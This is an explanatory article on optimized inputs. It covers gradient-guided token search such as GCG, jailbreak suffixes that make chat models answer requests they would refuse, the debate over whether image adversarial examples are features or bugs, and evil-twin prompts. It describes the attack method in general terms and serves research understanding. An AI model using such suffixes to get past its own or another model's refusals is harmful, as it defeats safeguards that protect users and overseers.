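# Why optimized inputs that look meaningless to humans still steer model behavior

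## What is an optimized input, and how is it found?

An optimized input is an input to a neural network that an automated search has built to produce a behaviour chosen in advance. The goal might be to make an image classifier label a photograph of a cat as a toaster, or to make a language model follow any sentence with a weather report. The search doesn't require the result to make sense to people, and often it doesn't. Changes to images are usually too faint to see. Optimized text tends to be a jumble of word fragments, stray punctuation and scraps of several languages, but the model can respond to it as reliably as to a plain instruction.

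Optimized inputs matter for security because some of them make chatbots answer requests they would otherwise refuse. They are also evidence about what networks learn, though researchers disagree about how to interpret it. Following that disagreement takes some knowledge of how a language model processes text, which also makes it less surprising that these strings work at all.

### From text to activations

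A language model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments or symbols from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how the transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes them. Each token picks out one row of a large table, and that row, a long list of numbers, is the token's embedding. From then on, the model works only with numbers, and it never checks whether the tokens form a sentence. Half a Romanian word next to a closing bracket is converted to embeddings in the same way as "good morning".

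The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at each token position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. A standard layer has two parts, attention and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, and one leaves out some rescaling, the update is

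$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The vector at the end is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the layers have added along the way.

The MLP treats each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. At position $i$, an attention head (one of several that run in parallel in each layer) computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and then adds

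$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

to the stream at $i$, where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and the two matrices are fixed by training. The weights settle where information comes from and the matrices settle what the head copies. Since the weights sum to one, a head that puts more weight on one stretch of text must put less on the rest. So a string at the end of a prompt can change the reply in two ways, by contributing content of its own or by crowding out the content of everything before it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) reports crowding-out of this sort at the last few tokens before a chat model's reply.

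After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the input, and runs the computation again.

The numbers a model computes between input and output are its activations. A person can't interpret a vector of several thousand activations by looking at it, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents and uses. Much of this work assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction, a vector $\phi$ in the same space as the activation vector $h$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under this assumption, the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $h$ changes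 the model's behaviour accordingly. For example, in two dimensions, let $\phi = (0.6, 0.8)$ be the direction for "this is about weather" and let $h = (3, 1)$. The projection is $1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6$. Adding $2\phi$ moves $h$ to $(4.2, 2.6)$ and raises the projection to 4.6, so a model that uses this direction should now talk more about weather.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and whether a feature appears to be a direction can depend on how researchers describe it. In a small network trained on move records from the board game Othello,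 a linear readout of whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers instead tested whether the stone was "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99%, which showed that the network did represent the board as directions.

Researchers have found a direction that steers refusal, but Barez and colleagues point out that finding one such direction does not show that the model represents the behaviour only there. The word "feature" also has several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things it can refer to inside a model, including single neurons and directions, while researchers on image classifiers use it for any pattern in the input that helps to predict the label.

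### Searching for tokens

Take a harmless goal. The prompt is "My sister plays the cello", followed by twenty empty slots, and the aim is to fill the slots so that the model continues with "Tomorrow will be mostly cloudy". The search needs a number to push down, and the usual choice is the loss

$$L = -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt and slots}),$$

where $p$ multiplies together the probabilities of the target's tokens, each given everything before it. If the model gives the forecast a chance of one in a million, the loss is about 13.8. At one in two it is about 0.7.

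The next step would be easy with an image, because one could reduce the loss by making each pixel very slightly lighter or darker. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because a token like "cello" can only be swapped for a different token. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and twenty slots, trying every possible swap would take 2.56 million runs of the model to choose a single change.

The gradient offers a shortcut. It measures how the loss would respond if the embedding in a given slot moved a little in any direction, even to places where no token lies. That gives a rough forecast of the effect of replacing token $a$ by token $b$ in slot $i$:

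$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)^\top \nabla_{e_i} L,$$

with $e_a$ and $e_b$ the two embeddings. One forward run and one backward run of the model yield the gradient for all the slots at once, and the rest is cheap arithmetic. The forecast is often wrong, since a swap is a jump and the gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood. So the search uses it to draw up a shortlist, runs the model on some of the shortlisted swaps to get their true losses, keeps the best one, and repeats.

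Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of ranking swaps by gradient to text research in *HotFlip*, where they changed single characters in news articles until a classifier assigned the wrong topic. The edited articles stayed readable, and the median accuracy of human readers fell by less than two percentage points. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, then searched for short sequences that would work on any input from a dataset. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the same method to find words that would bring out what a model called RoBERTa had already learned about the tone of film reviews. The model judged 91.4% of test sentences correctly with an incoherent string of optimized words, compared with 85.2% with a sensible handwritten prompt.

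Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) then introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG is closely related to AutoPrompt, but it considers swaps at all positions in each round, while AutoPrompt chooses one position first. They used it to attack chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. The chat models of 2023 are long out of date, but GCG remains a standard source of unreadable strings, and researchers in 2026 still use it to study newer models.

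### Why the results are unreadable

Twenty slots and 128,000 tokens allow $128{,}000^{20}$ strings, or about $10^{102}$. Even on the generous assumption that a writer of sensible English has a thousand good choices at every slot, only $10^{60}$ of these strings are readable, or one in every $10^{42}$. The weather loss above has no term for readability, so a search guided by it is very unlikely to end on a readable string. A search that swaps one token at a time would also have to pass through many ungrammatical strings to get from one good sentence to another, and nothing in the loss would steer it back to readable text.

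The count alone does not show that gibberish works *better* than language. A more telling case is the evil twin, an unreadable prompt optimized to produce nearly the same outputs as a given ordinary prompt. The ordinary prompt is itself a perfect, readable solution, yet the search still tends to settle on garble. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe et al., 2023) tested a penalty for improbable text. The penalty made the prompts more fluent but the match worse, and the search without it came closer to the original's behaviour on about 70 of 100 prompts. Restricting the search to common English tokens removed many of the odd symbols and made no significant difference to the match. At least for this kind of search, a close match may therefore depend on incoherent text but not on odd symbols.

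### Kinds of optimized input

The literature covers several quite different objects, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to another.

An adversarial image perturbation is a small change to the pixels of an ordinary picture that changes the label a classifier assigns, though a person still sees the original picture. Text has no exact equivalent, because a reader can notice even one changed token. An optimized text string is plainly visible but makes no sense to the reader.

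A classifier trigger is a short sequence that pushes a text classifier toward a chosen label whatever the input. The trigger need not be nonsense, even when its effect looks senseless. Wallace and colleagues found a single ordinary English word that, when placed in front of a sentence, made a model mislabel 99.43% of the examples in one class.

An evil twin replaces a whole prompt, so it has to produce the content of the reply. An adversarial suffix follows a request that remains intact and legible, so it only has to make the model answer where it would otherwise refuse. A suffix therefore probably needs much less information than a twin, and an explanation that fits suffixes well may not explain twins.

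### Three explanations and how to test them

One explanation is that optimized inputs contain real features. On this view, the model learned these patterns because they are useful on ordinary data, and people cannot read them because human perception is limited. If so, the patterns should also be useful outside the attack. It would be strong evidence for this explanation if a new model trained only on such patterns did well on normal examples, and experiments on so-called non-robust features in images use this kind of test. Transfer, where a string works on a model for which nobody optimized it, is also evidence, but weaker than it first appears, because two models trained on similar data may have learned the same accidental patterns as well as the same useful ones.

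A second explanation is that the string moves the activations along a direction the model already uses, such as the one linked to refusal, and that any string producing the same movement would work as well. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that GCG suffixes shifted several models toward features with labels such as "harmful-content generation" and "secret disclosure" before the models began to reply. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was in a feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher. The suffixes do look like ciphers, but this shift may show only that the model detects strange text.

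A measured shift in activations is weak evidence on its own, because any string that changes the output has to change the activations somewhere. A stronger test is to undo the shift while leaving the string in place and see whether the ordinary behaviour returns, then produce the shift without the string and see whether the unusual behaviour appears. Removing a component or direction in this way is called ablation. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, which distinguished optimized prompts from natural ones with high accuracy. Setting the activations that distinguished them to zero harmed the natural prompts about as much as the optimized ones in most layers, which counts against the idea that those activations were what made the optimized prompts work.

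The third explanation is that the strings exploit artifacts, which are accidents of the training data, vocabulary or weights that represent no useful concept. For instance, a token that rarely occurred in training may have an embedding that training never properly adjusted. If this explanation is right, simple statistics about the data should predict, without any search, which tokens work, and repairing the data or changing the vocabulary should remove the effect.

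Wallace and colleagues ran the statistical half of that test on two datasets and got two answers. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For each word $w$ and label $c$ they computed the pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which is high when the two occur together more often than chance would produce. The triggers that their search had found ranked near the top. They then skipped the search, took words with the highest PMI for "contradiction", and put them in front of sentences that did follow. One model's accuracy on those pairs fell from about 89% to under 4%. It is hard to ask for a cleaner case of an artifact.

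On SQuAD, by contrast, a reading test in which the model picks a stretch of a paragraph as its answer, triggers built from high-PMI words did barely better than pasting the desired wrong answer into the paragraph. But when the researchers cut each question to its first word ("when?", "who?"), the triggers found by search succeeded between 96% and 100% of the time. The models had learned to look for a phrase of the right type and to neglect the rest of the question. That rule is crude, but it isn't an accident of vocabulary, since a "when" question does call for a date.

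More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and probably often is. A neglected token's embedding might happen to point partly along the direction for a real concept, so the token would push the model toward that concept by accident. Even the seemingly clear case from SNLI is ambiguous. The trigger words predict the label throughout the dataset, including in examples the model never saw, so they are real features by the definition image researchers use. They count as artifacts only because the association comes from how people put the dataset together, and finding that out requires sentences from another source.

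## Are the patterns that fool image classifiers real features?

As with the trigger words in SNLI, a pattern that predicts an image's label may be a real feature or an artifact. Researchers have taken the experiments further with images because they can change a picture too slightly for people to see and then train models on the changed pictures.

By 2019, researchers had known for several years that a change too faint to see could turn an image classifier's correct answer into a confident mistake. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these changes work because they alter patterns that really do predict the label. People don't notice these patterns, but a network that uses them classifies ordinary pictures more accurately. Most earlier explanations treated the mistakes as aberrations. Some researchers suggested that the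 network had overfitted its training data, a problem that better training should fix. Others suggested that images have so many dimensions that some bad input lies close to every good one.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Take a network that separates cats ($y = +1$) from dogs ($y = -1$). Ilyas and colleagues call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature, and they scale it to have mean zero and variance one over the data. A measure of how pointed the ears are would qualify, and so would a weighted sum of pixel values that looks like noise. The feature is *useful* if it agrees with the label on average, that is, if for some $\rho > 0$

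$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho.$$

It is *robustly useful* if some agreement survives the most damaging change that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes to the image $x$, such as those that change each pixel value by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. The infimum gives the worst case for each image. A *non-robust* feature is useful but fails the second test even for $\gamma = 0$, so the worst allowed changes reverse its average relation to the label.

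A feature can be both informative and fragile. Suppose that two features are equally useful, with an average of 0.5 for $y \cdot f(x)$, and that each is a weighted sum of pixel values, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, plus a constant. If each pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst change lowers $y \cdot f(x)$ by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the first feature gives each of them a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, a change of 0.01 per value, on a scale from 0 to 1, lowers the average by about 1.54, to −1.04, so the feature now points to the wrong class on average. If the absolute weights of the second feature add up to only 20, the same size of change lowers its average by 0.2, to 0.3, which still points to the correct class.

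Ordinary training adjusts the network to use whatever predicts the label, whether that is an ear or a faint texture. Adversarial training, the standard remedy, first alters each training image, within a set limit, in the way that most increases the network's error. The network then gains nothing by relying on features that such a change can reverse.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, considered the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features by this standard. For any robust feature, such as a measure of ear shape, one can construct a fragile counterpart by adding a term that is zero on every natural image but grows very large under some tiny change. The existence of non-robust features therefore means little. It matters more whether networks rely on fragile patterns that carry information of their own, and only an experiment can settle that.

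### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cat, deer and ship. They trained an ordinary network on it. For every training picture, they then picked a new class, searched for a tiny change that would make this network classify the picture as the new class, and relabeled the changed picture to match. Finally, they trained a second network from scratch on the changed pictures alone and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

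The pictures were relabeled in two ways. In the random version, each picture's new class was chosen at random, so about one in ten kept its true label. In the shifted version, each class was replaced by the next one on the list, so cats were labeled "deer", deer were labeled "dogs", and a person would find every label wrong.

| Training data for the second network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
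|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. Chance is harder to determine on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts larger photographs into nine broad groups, because 118 of its 203 original categories are dogs. CIFAR-10 therefore gives the clearer comparison.

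The shifted result is the surprising one because the visible content in that training set predicts the label perfectly. Every picture of a cat, for example, has the label "deer". A network that learned this rule would call clean cats deer and get almost everything wrong. If the tiny changes were only glitches of the first network, learning them wouldn't help either, because a clean photograph of a deer wouldn't contain them. Yet the second network classified 43.7% of clean pictures correctly and followed the shifted rule on only 16.2%. So the changes towards "deer" must have contained something that real deer pictures also contain.

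A control supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues built the shifted set with an adversarially trained network, which makes little use of fragile patterns, the outcome reversed. The second network gave the true label for 5.8% of the pictures and followed the shifted rule on 65.5%.

Another experiment instead tried to remove the fragile patterns from the data. The researchers took an adversarially trained network and, for each training picture, altered an unrelated picture until it produced the same activations in the network's last layer as the original. The altered pictures should keep only the features of the originals that this network uses. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures reached 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% under a small attack. A network trained on the original data reached only 4.5% under the same attack.

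This second result has held up less well. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their network trained on the "robust" pictures kept 42.2% accuracy when each pixel value could move by 3 steps out of 255. At 8 steps it kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network still had 61.6%. They concluded that the supposedly purified pictures again contained fragile features. The relabelling experiment replicated much better, with 62.0% accuracy for the random version and 33.4% for the shifted one.

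### Could the information have come from somewhere else?

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the work, with replies, in August 2019. Two of the comments proposed other ways the second network could have learned to classify clean pictures.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that visible features had leaked into the altered pictures. Suppose a feature is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, and an attack can move it by only 0.1. The attack can't reverse the feature. But if the new labels are random, the feature starts with no relation to them, and a consistent push of 0.1 towards the new label creates a weak one that a network could learn. To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear model on the altered pictures using only provably robust features. With random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on clean pictures, well above chance. With shifted labels, it reached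 6.8%, below chance, as expected if robust features lead the model to the wrong label. The random-label experiment therefore overstates the case for non-robust features, and the argument has to rest on the shifted-label experiment.

The other suggestion was that the first network had passed on what it had learned through distillation, a standard technique in which one network is trained on the outputs of another. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test pictures correctly. He used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered, wrongly labelled pictures classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to assign digits to photographs of clothing, so that a dress might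 be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the labelled clothing photographs then classified 91% of real handwritten digits correctly.

Wallace's experiments show that a network can learn from labels that look absurd, even without adversarial changes to the pictures. They don't fully explain the shifted result, though. In his experiments, the first network chose the labels, so the labels contained information about what it had learned. In the shifted set, a fixed rule determines each label from the true class, so the first network could pass on what it had learned only through the tiny changes to the pictures. In Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*, the original team accepted that something like distillation was taking place, but said that the first network passes features to the second, as they had originally hypothesized.

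This reply doesn't quite cover one of Wallace's examples. He gave 32 random points in a plane random labels, so that there was nothing real to learn, and trained a small network to memorise them. A second network, trained only on mislabelled adversarial versions of the points, still got 23 of the 32 original labels right. Mislabelled adversarial examples can therefore pass on what a network has merely memorised. But Wallace tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised. Ilyas and colleagues tested theirs on new pictures, where memorisation should not help, which is why their result is evidence about the data.

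### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

Even if many adversarial changes contain real features, some may not. Nakkiran tried to make some that don't. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design, which differed only in their random starting weights. He then searched for a change that would fool the target while the other ten still gave the true label. Any pattern that all the networks had learned from the data would have affected the ten as well, so the search had to find something peculiar to the target.

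Under one common limit on the size of the change, ordinary adversarial pictures fooled the target network in 99.9% of cases and a freshly trained network in 82.5%. Nakkiran's pictures fooled the target in 99.3% of cases but a fresh network in 1.7%. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds. A network trained on the ordinary adversarial pictures classified 33.2% of clean pictures correctly. A network trained on his pictures classified 2.8% correctly and followed the shifted rule on 70.8%, so it had learned the visible content and nothing from the changes.

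He also built a dataset with no fragile pattern to find. Every image was all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A perfect classifier could tolerate changes that moved every pixel almost halfway from black to white. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, failed on nearly every test image after a change about ninety times smaller. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. Here the vulnerability came from memorising the wrong labels, and cleaner labels or shorter training would have prevented it.

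Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples were features. They had argued that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because a network without bugs would still use fragile patterns that predict the label. They also said that Nakkiran's result supported their view. They had already found that the network designs that learned most from the shifted set were also the ones that ordinary adversarial examples fooled most often. Nakkiran's examples fit the same trend, since they fool no other network and a new network learns nothing from them.

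One of Nakkiran's results counts against the claim that networks prefer non-robust features to visible ones. Under a different limit on the changes, his network trained on ordinary adversarial pictures got 23.7% of the true labels right and followed the shifted rule on 40.4%. It had learned the non-robust features, since 23.7% is well above chance, but it relied more on what a person would see. Which kind of feature a network relies on more appears to depend on the details of the attack.

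Crawford and colleagues turned Nakkiran's idea into a measurement. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starts and averaged the copies' output probabilities, giving $\tilde f$. They then compared this average for the original picture $x$ and the adversarial one $x'$:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\bar d(y, y')}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The denominator is the average of the same distance between clean pictures of the two classes, such as cats and deer. A score near 1 means the copies respond as if the cat had become a deer, so the change has probably altered a pattern they all learned. A score near 0 means only the attacked network was fooled. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs.

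The proportions depend heavily on how much the attack may change the picture. The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial pictures that scored below 0.10, the loosest of three cut-offs for counting one as a bug. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Largest change to a pixel value (steps out of 255) | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | SVHN, ordinary training | SVHN, adversarial training |
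|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | – | – | – |
| 3 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% | – |
| 5 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 16 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 32 | – | 3.5% | – | 1.3% |

On CIFAR-10, most successful attacks that make very small changes are bugs, and nearly all those that make larger changes are features. The first result depends on the cut-off, because only 23.1% of the pictures at one step scored below 0.01. Stronger attacks also produce bugs. At three steps, the attack reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 3.7%, and about four in ten of the successes were still bugs by the looser standard.

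Two further results suggest that bugs and shared features are different weaknesses rather than two ends of an arbitrary scale. First, Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped or slightly rotated adversarial pictures, as they had done with the training data. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept their false label 95.1% of the time. Pictures made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network returned to the right answer. Second, sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights that still perform well when changed slightly, reduced only one of the two weaknesses. On CIFAR-10 it cut the share of bugs at one step from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it had no effect on the size of the change needed to alter the shared features, which adversarial training roughly quadrupled.

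However, networks trained on the same data may learn the same accidental patterns, and the score will count those as features. Other evidence from transfer has the same problem. The score can't separate a useful concept from a quirk like the SNLI trigger words, and it doesn't explain why networks share a weakness. A rival account attributes shared weaknesses partly to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

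### Useful for what?

One way to tell a real property of the world from a quirk is to test whether it helps with more than one task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made non-robust pictures by the matching procedure described above, but with an ordinary network in place of a robust one, and then trained new networks on them in four ways. One was the usual training with labels. The other three used no labels and trained the network to recognise two altered versions of a picture as the same (contrastive learning), fill in hidden parts of a picture, or remove noise from it (diffusion). They then tested how well a linear classifier could predict the class from what each network had learned.

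Li and colleagues expressed each score as a fraction of what the same method achieved with natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust pictures kept at least 0.79 of the natural score with all four methods, while non-robust pictures kept as little as 0.31. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, non-robust pictures kept 0.65 of the natural score with labels but only 0.14 with diffusion training, where robust pictures kept 0.86. Adversarial pictures also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but badly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. The researchers concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

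How damaging this result is depends on what "real" means. It is a serious problem for the view that fragile patterns are as much a part of deer as antlers are, but less of a problem for the narrower claim that they predict the label, which Li and colleagues confirm for training with labels. The task was also harder for the three other methods than the comparison suggests. A non-robust picture looks like one thing, and only a faint pattern in it corresponds to its label. A network that has to fill in missing patches can do very well by representing what is plainly visible, and the faint pattern helps it little. If it doesn't learn the pattern, that doesn't prove the pattern is uninformative.

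There is also evidence that the fragile patterns are less alien than they look. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) proposed that a non-robust feature might respond either to a statistical artifact unconnected to anything visible or to a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. That texture looks like nothing in particular on its own, but it normally appears with the rest of the dog. They called features of the second kind entangled with robust ones.

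Springer and colleagues tested whether robust and non-robust features are related. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they trained networks on relabelled adversarial pictures, which should teach only non-robust features. They then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt from an adversarially trained network's activations, which should contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should do no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the network trained with random labels scored between 21% and 23%. Leakage of robust features into the training pictures could account for some of that, so the network trained with shifted labels is the better test. It scored between 11% and 14% on CIFAR-10, and between 22% and 24% on a nine-class set of ImageNet photographs, where they put chance at about 11%.

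The CIFAR-10 margin is small. The test also assumes that the rebuilt pictures contain no non-robust features, but Crawford and colleagues found that pictures of this type do contain them. They attributed this to entanglement, citing Springer and colleagues. If robust features are partly made of non-robust ones, nobody can extract the robust features alone. That is plausible, but it also means that the pictures in Springer's test can't be as free of non-robust features as its design requires. Entanglement probably accounts for some non-robust features, but how many is unknown.

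### Are the patterns meaningless to people?

All this work assumes that people can't see what the network responds to. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this assumption in eight experiments with 1,800 online participants. They told most participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess the answers. The pictures included abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled "bagel" or "pinwheel", and coloured static that earlier researchers had called "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Others were altered handwritten digits, photographs with a noisy patch in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

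People did better than chance in every experiment Zhou and Firestone ran. In the first, participants saw an abstract pattern with two labels, the machine's and a random one, and picked the machine's label 74% of the time. The results hardly changed when the researchers asked "What is this?" without mentioning the machine and gave participants 48 labels to choose from.

Their headline figures, however, measured how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance, and many of those people did so only slightly more often. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated the average agreement. The table compares the two measures.

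| Pictures and task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight pictures to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
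| Photographs with a noisy patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Textured 3D objects | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

When participants chose from 48 labels, matching the machine on two of the 48 pictures was enough to count as agreeing with it. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have met this threshold. None of the 335 people who did the two versions of this task matched the machine on half of the pictures.

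They then ran five experiments to find out what explained the remaining agreement. In the first, 200 people chose from four labels for each of ten abstract patterns. For half of them, the three wrong labels were random, and agreement was 49.8%, against 25% by chance. For the other half, the researchers picked wrong labels that shared some obvious property with the picture. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%. Measured in standard deviations across participants, the advantage over chance fell from 1.54 to 0.30. The network had chosen "volcano" with over 99% confidence from a thousand labels, including these three alternatives.

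The choice of image mattered just as much. Researchers had made several abstract patterns for each class, and the network was equally confident about all of them. Agreement was far above chance for the pattern that people had rated most like its class, but significantly below chance for the one they had rated least like it. When Dujmović and colleagues generated their own static-like images, people's choices were at chance overall, and no single image did significantly better.

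The most telling experiment used 20 pictures on which at least nine out of ten different networks agreed. People should have found these pictures easy to label if the networks agreed because of properties that people also see. They did well again when the alternative labels were random, but fell slightly below chance when the alternatives were well chosen. Two networks picked at random gave such a picture the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a pattern must be meaningful to people if it transfers between networks. People do seem to get something from many of these images, such as a colour or a curve, which rules out some labels but leaves several others possible.

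The pictures in these experiments had visible patterns, so the results don't bear directly on the invisible changes that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known picture of a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. They pointed out that the reason might be the limits of eyesight rather than how the brain recognises objects, since some of these changes are too small even to alter what a monitor displays. Dujmović and colleagues answered that visual acuity can't fully explain the difference between people and networks, because networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes in ways anyone can see.

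Faint changes can also affect people a little. In an earlier study that both papers discuss, participants saw altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second. They were slightly more likely to call a cat a dog if the change pushed networks towards "dog", and their accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points. But the researchers had built a model of the human retina into the search, so the patterns were partly tailored to human vision. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle changes which fool networks also bias human choices. The patterns are therefore not entirely meaningless to people, though they affect people much less than networks. A network may confidently call an elephant a clock when a person looking at the same picture still sees an elephant.

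A last kind of experiment examines which inputs a network treats as the same. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network as a natural input does. Ilyas and colleagues made pictures close to this by matching an ordinary network's activations. The network's last layer responded to these pictures as it did to the target picture, but to a person they mostly still looked like the unrelated picture that the search had started from. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather and colleagues, 2023) describes metamers made for many networks that process images or sounds. People often couldn't recognise metamers that matched activations at a late stage. Changing how the networks were trained made the metamers more recognisable but didn't close the gap between human and network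 recognition. Other networks also had trouble recognising the metamers, and they tended to fail on the same ones that people did. This suggests that at least part of the reason people can't recognise a metamer is specific to the network that produced it and has little to do with human eyesight.

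## Can a nonsense prompt carry the meaning of an ordinary one?

Unreadable prompts called evil twins are a rough text counterpart to model metamers. A metamer matches activations inside the network, whereas an evil twin only has to match the outputs of an ordinary prompt. The model may therefore represent both prompts as having the same meaning, or it may produce the same outputs through different internal computations.

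### Matching the replies to an ordinary prompt

Melamed and colleagues begin with an ordinary prompt $p^*$ and let the model reply to it 100 times. They then search for a prompt $p$ that makes those same replies as probable as possible. To measure how close they have come, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of each reply $d$ under the two prompts and averages over replies to the original:

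$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\left[\log P(d \mid p^*) - \log P(d \mid p)\right].$$

Suppose the ordinary prompt asks for a good pet, and the model answers "cat" with probability 0.5, "dog" with 0.3 and "rabbit" with 0.2. A candidate twin gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence is

$$0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.3 \ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.4} + 0.2 \ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.2} \approx 0.112 - 0.086 + 0 = 0.026.$$

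A worse candidate that gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 scores about 0.68. Only a perfect match scores zero. The first term in the general formula doesn't depend on $p$, so the search can ignore it and raise the probability of the 100 sampled replies.

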